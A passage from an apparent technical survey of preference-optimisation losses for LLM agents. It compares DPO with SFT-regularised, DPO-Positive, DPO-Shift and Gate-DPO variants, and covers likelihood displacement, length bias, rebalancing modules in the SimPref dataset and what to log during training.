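Chen and Yuille report no such probabilities either, though they argue that the SFT term in Agentic-DPO stops the expert's action from losing probability. In their proof, they assume that training can adjust each action's logit independently. Under that assumption, the contrastive term alone makes the expert's action more likely at the start of training. The proof therefore leaves out the shared representations that caused displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

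The closest measurement comes from reinforcement learning. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked search agents during training with GRPO. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability the model assigned to correct runs fell while the reward rose. That probability then dropped sharply, and training collapsed, partly because GRPO penalises every action in a failed run. By step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a search that found the same documents as a correct run.

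Step labels avoid that cause, because an annotator can accept a good search whatever happens later. But Deng and colleagues also blame the similarity between the model's internal representations of right and wrong outputs, which could affect training on step labels too. They fixed GRPO by adding a penalty that applies only when a whole action becomes less probable, and only to the tokens responsible. With the penalty, a 7B instruction-tuned model's average score on seven question sets rose to 0.483, from a best of 0.396 before collapse.

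### Changing the loss

An added SFT term prevents displacement more directly, by subtracting a multiple of $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ from the loss. DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues' repair, adds a penalty only if the accepted output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\text{margin} = \hat{r}_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y^-) - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)$$

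Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected output's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1, so that pushing it down earns less. Applying these changes to Ana's plans shows how they separate the two outcomes that DPO treats alike:

| Loss, with $\beta = 0.05$ | Accepted plan rises to −18, library plan falls to −25 | Accepted plan falls to −22, library plan falls to −29 |
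|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| DPO with an SFT term, weight 0.01 | 0.734 | 0.774 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.554 | 0.798 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | 0.576 | 0.598 |

The SFT term adds hardly any computation, because DPO already calculates the accepted output's probability. However, it keeps training the model to imitate the accepted text, including any faults in GPT-4o's writing, and giving it a large weight can overwhelm the comparison with rejected outputs. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more. Agentic-DPO also improved on imitation alone only with the SFT term, though this doesn't show whether displacement was the reason.

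DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the accepted output becomes less likely than it was before training. This penalty can outweigh the preference, as in the table, where the loss is higher than its starting value of 0.693.

DPO-Shift accepts a smaller margin between the preferred and rejected responses to keep the preferred response more likely. Yang and colleagues calculated that this trade would help for 71.4% of the chat pairs they examined, because lowering the probability of the rejected response would also lower that of the preferred one. In one of their examples, from the UltraFeedback dataset, both responses are the single word "Female." A model can't learn a useful preference from such a pair with any loss function, so removing exact duplicates is a sensible first step.

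Mouiche and Bahi compared DPO-Shift with IPO, Cal-DPO and their own method, Gate-DPO, on Pythia-410M. IPO and Cal-DPO discourage the margin between preferred and rejected outputs from growing without limit. Gate-DPO lowers the probability of a rejected output less strongly once its tokens have become improbable. With their main settings, a rejected output keeps 99% of its weight if its tokens have a typical probability of 20%, but only 8% if that probability is 5%.

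| Method | Change in preferred responses | Change in unrelated responses | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

The methods that protected preferred responses all produced a smaller margin, so margin is a poor basis for choosing a method. DPO-Shift barely helped here, although Yang and colleagues report that it largely fixed the problem on 7B and 8B models. Gate-DPO's threshold depends on the model. One version with an untuned threshold hardly activated on Pythia-410M, and its preferred responses still lost 5.4.

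### A learned taste for length

As with whole runs, training on single steps can reduce the loss through a difference in length alone. Suppose an annotator prefers an invitation of 100 tokens to one of 40, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1. The preferred invitation's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected one's by 4, which gives a margin of 0.30 that comes entirely from length. If the rejected output is longer, lowering the log-probability of every token also reduces the loss, but it makes the preferred output less likely, which is another case of displacement. In Razin and colleagues' data, the pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response.

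The labels can also contain a preference for length. Annotators wrote 593 lines of dialogue in SimPref, and each is the accepted output in three pairs, so about 17% of the dialogue pairs compare a line written by a person with one written by GPT-4o. If people write shorter lines, training on these pairs teaches the model to write shorter lines regardless of content.

One fix is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, as in SimPO and in RRHF, a ranking method that Liu and colleagues describe. Both invitations then gain 0.1 per token, and the gap disappears. But dividing also makes a decisive token count for less. If two 100-token plans differ only in the time of the rehearsal, and the log-probability of the right time rises by 6, the plan's average rises by only 0.06.

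Chen and Yuille use a milder correction that divides $\beta$ by the square root of the longer output's length. A pair whose longer output has 100 tokens gets a tenth of the usual $\beta$, and one whose longer output has four tokens gets half. This stops long pairs from dominating short ones, but both outputs in a pair still share one $\beta$, so the longer one keeps its advantage. No normalisation removes an annotator's preference for long or short answers. A developer can reduce the effect of that preference by choosing pairs of similar length, but this loses some labels.

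### When two modules supply most of the pairs

Actions and importance scores for memories make up 73.7% of SimPref's pairs, while reflections make up 2.0%. Most updates to the shared weights therefore come from actions and importance scores, even though the model also uses those weights to reflect. Gao and colleagues didn't test any correction for this imbalance.

An output type's share of the pairs is only a rough guide to its influence on training. A plan has many tokens through which it can change the weights, while a rating has only one or two. SFT also sums its loss over tokens, so long outputs may dominate SFT, and ratings may matter more in DPO than in SFT.

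A developer can rebalance the data by drawing pairs from small modules more often. Equal sampling gives each module a sixth of the updates. A compromise samples each in proportion to the square root of its number of pairs. For a training run of the same length, the numbers would be:

| Module | Pairs | Current share | Square-root share | Average uses of each pair, square-root | Average uses of each pair, equal |
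|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 22,592 | 39.5% | 29.6% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Action | 19,591 | 34.2% | 27.6% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dialogue | 10,573 | 18.4% | 20.3% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 2,199 | 3.8% | 9.2% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Reflection | 1,142 | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Reflection questions | 1,142 | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.3 | 8.4 |

Equal sampling would leave out more than half of the ratings and show the model each reflection pair about eight times. Those pairs come from only 571 decisions, so the model might memorise them, and each repetition would further lower the probability of the rejected reflections. Square-root sampling leaves out fewer ratings and repeats the reflection pairs less often. Training separate LoRA matrices for each module would stop the ratings from changing the reflections, but the reflection module would then have to learn from its 571 decisions alone.

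### What to log during training

DPO already computes the log-probabilities of both outputs under the policy and the reference model, so recording them takes almost no extra work. Developers should track the log-probabilities of accepted and rejected outputs separately for each module, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs, because Yang and colleagues found displacement on test data too. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) held each history fixed and calculated the probability of the next action for agents working in a terminal, which suggests that such logging is practical for agents.

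If the accepted output becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, training is working as intended. If both become less likely, the developer should sample new outputs from the same contexts to see what the model now produces instead. For importance scores, the developer can easily record the probabilities of all ten possible answers. If the probabilities of the accepted and rejected outputs barely change, training may have been too weak. This may be one reason DPO had a small effect in SimPref, which used a low learning rate and a single pass through the data.

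An average over all pairs can hide a serious problem in a module with few pairs. SimPref has about ten times as many pairs of importance scores as of plans. If accepted scores gained 0.5 in log-probability and accepted plans lost 5, the two changes would almost cancel in the overall average. The margin could rise in both modules while the accepted plans became about 150 times less likely.
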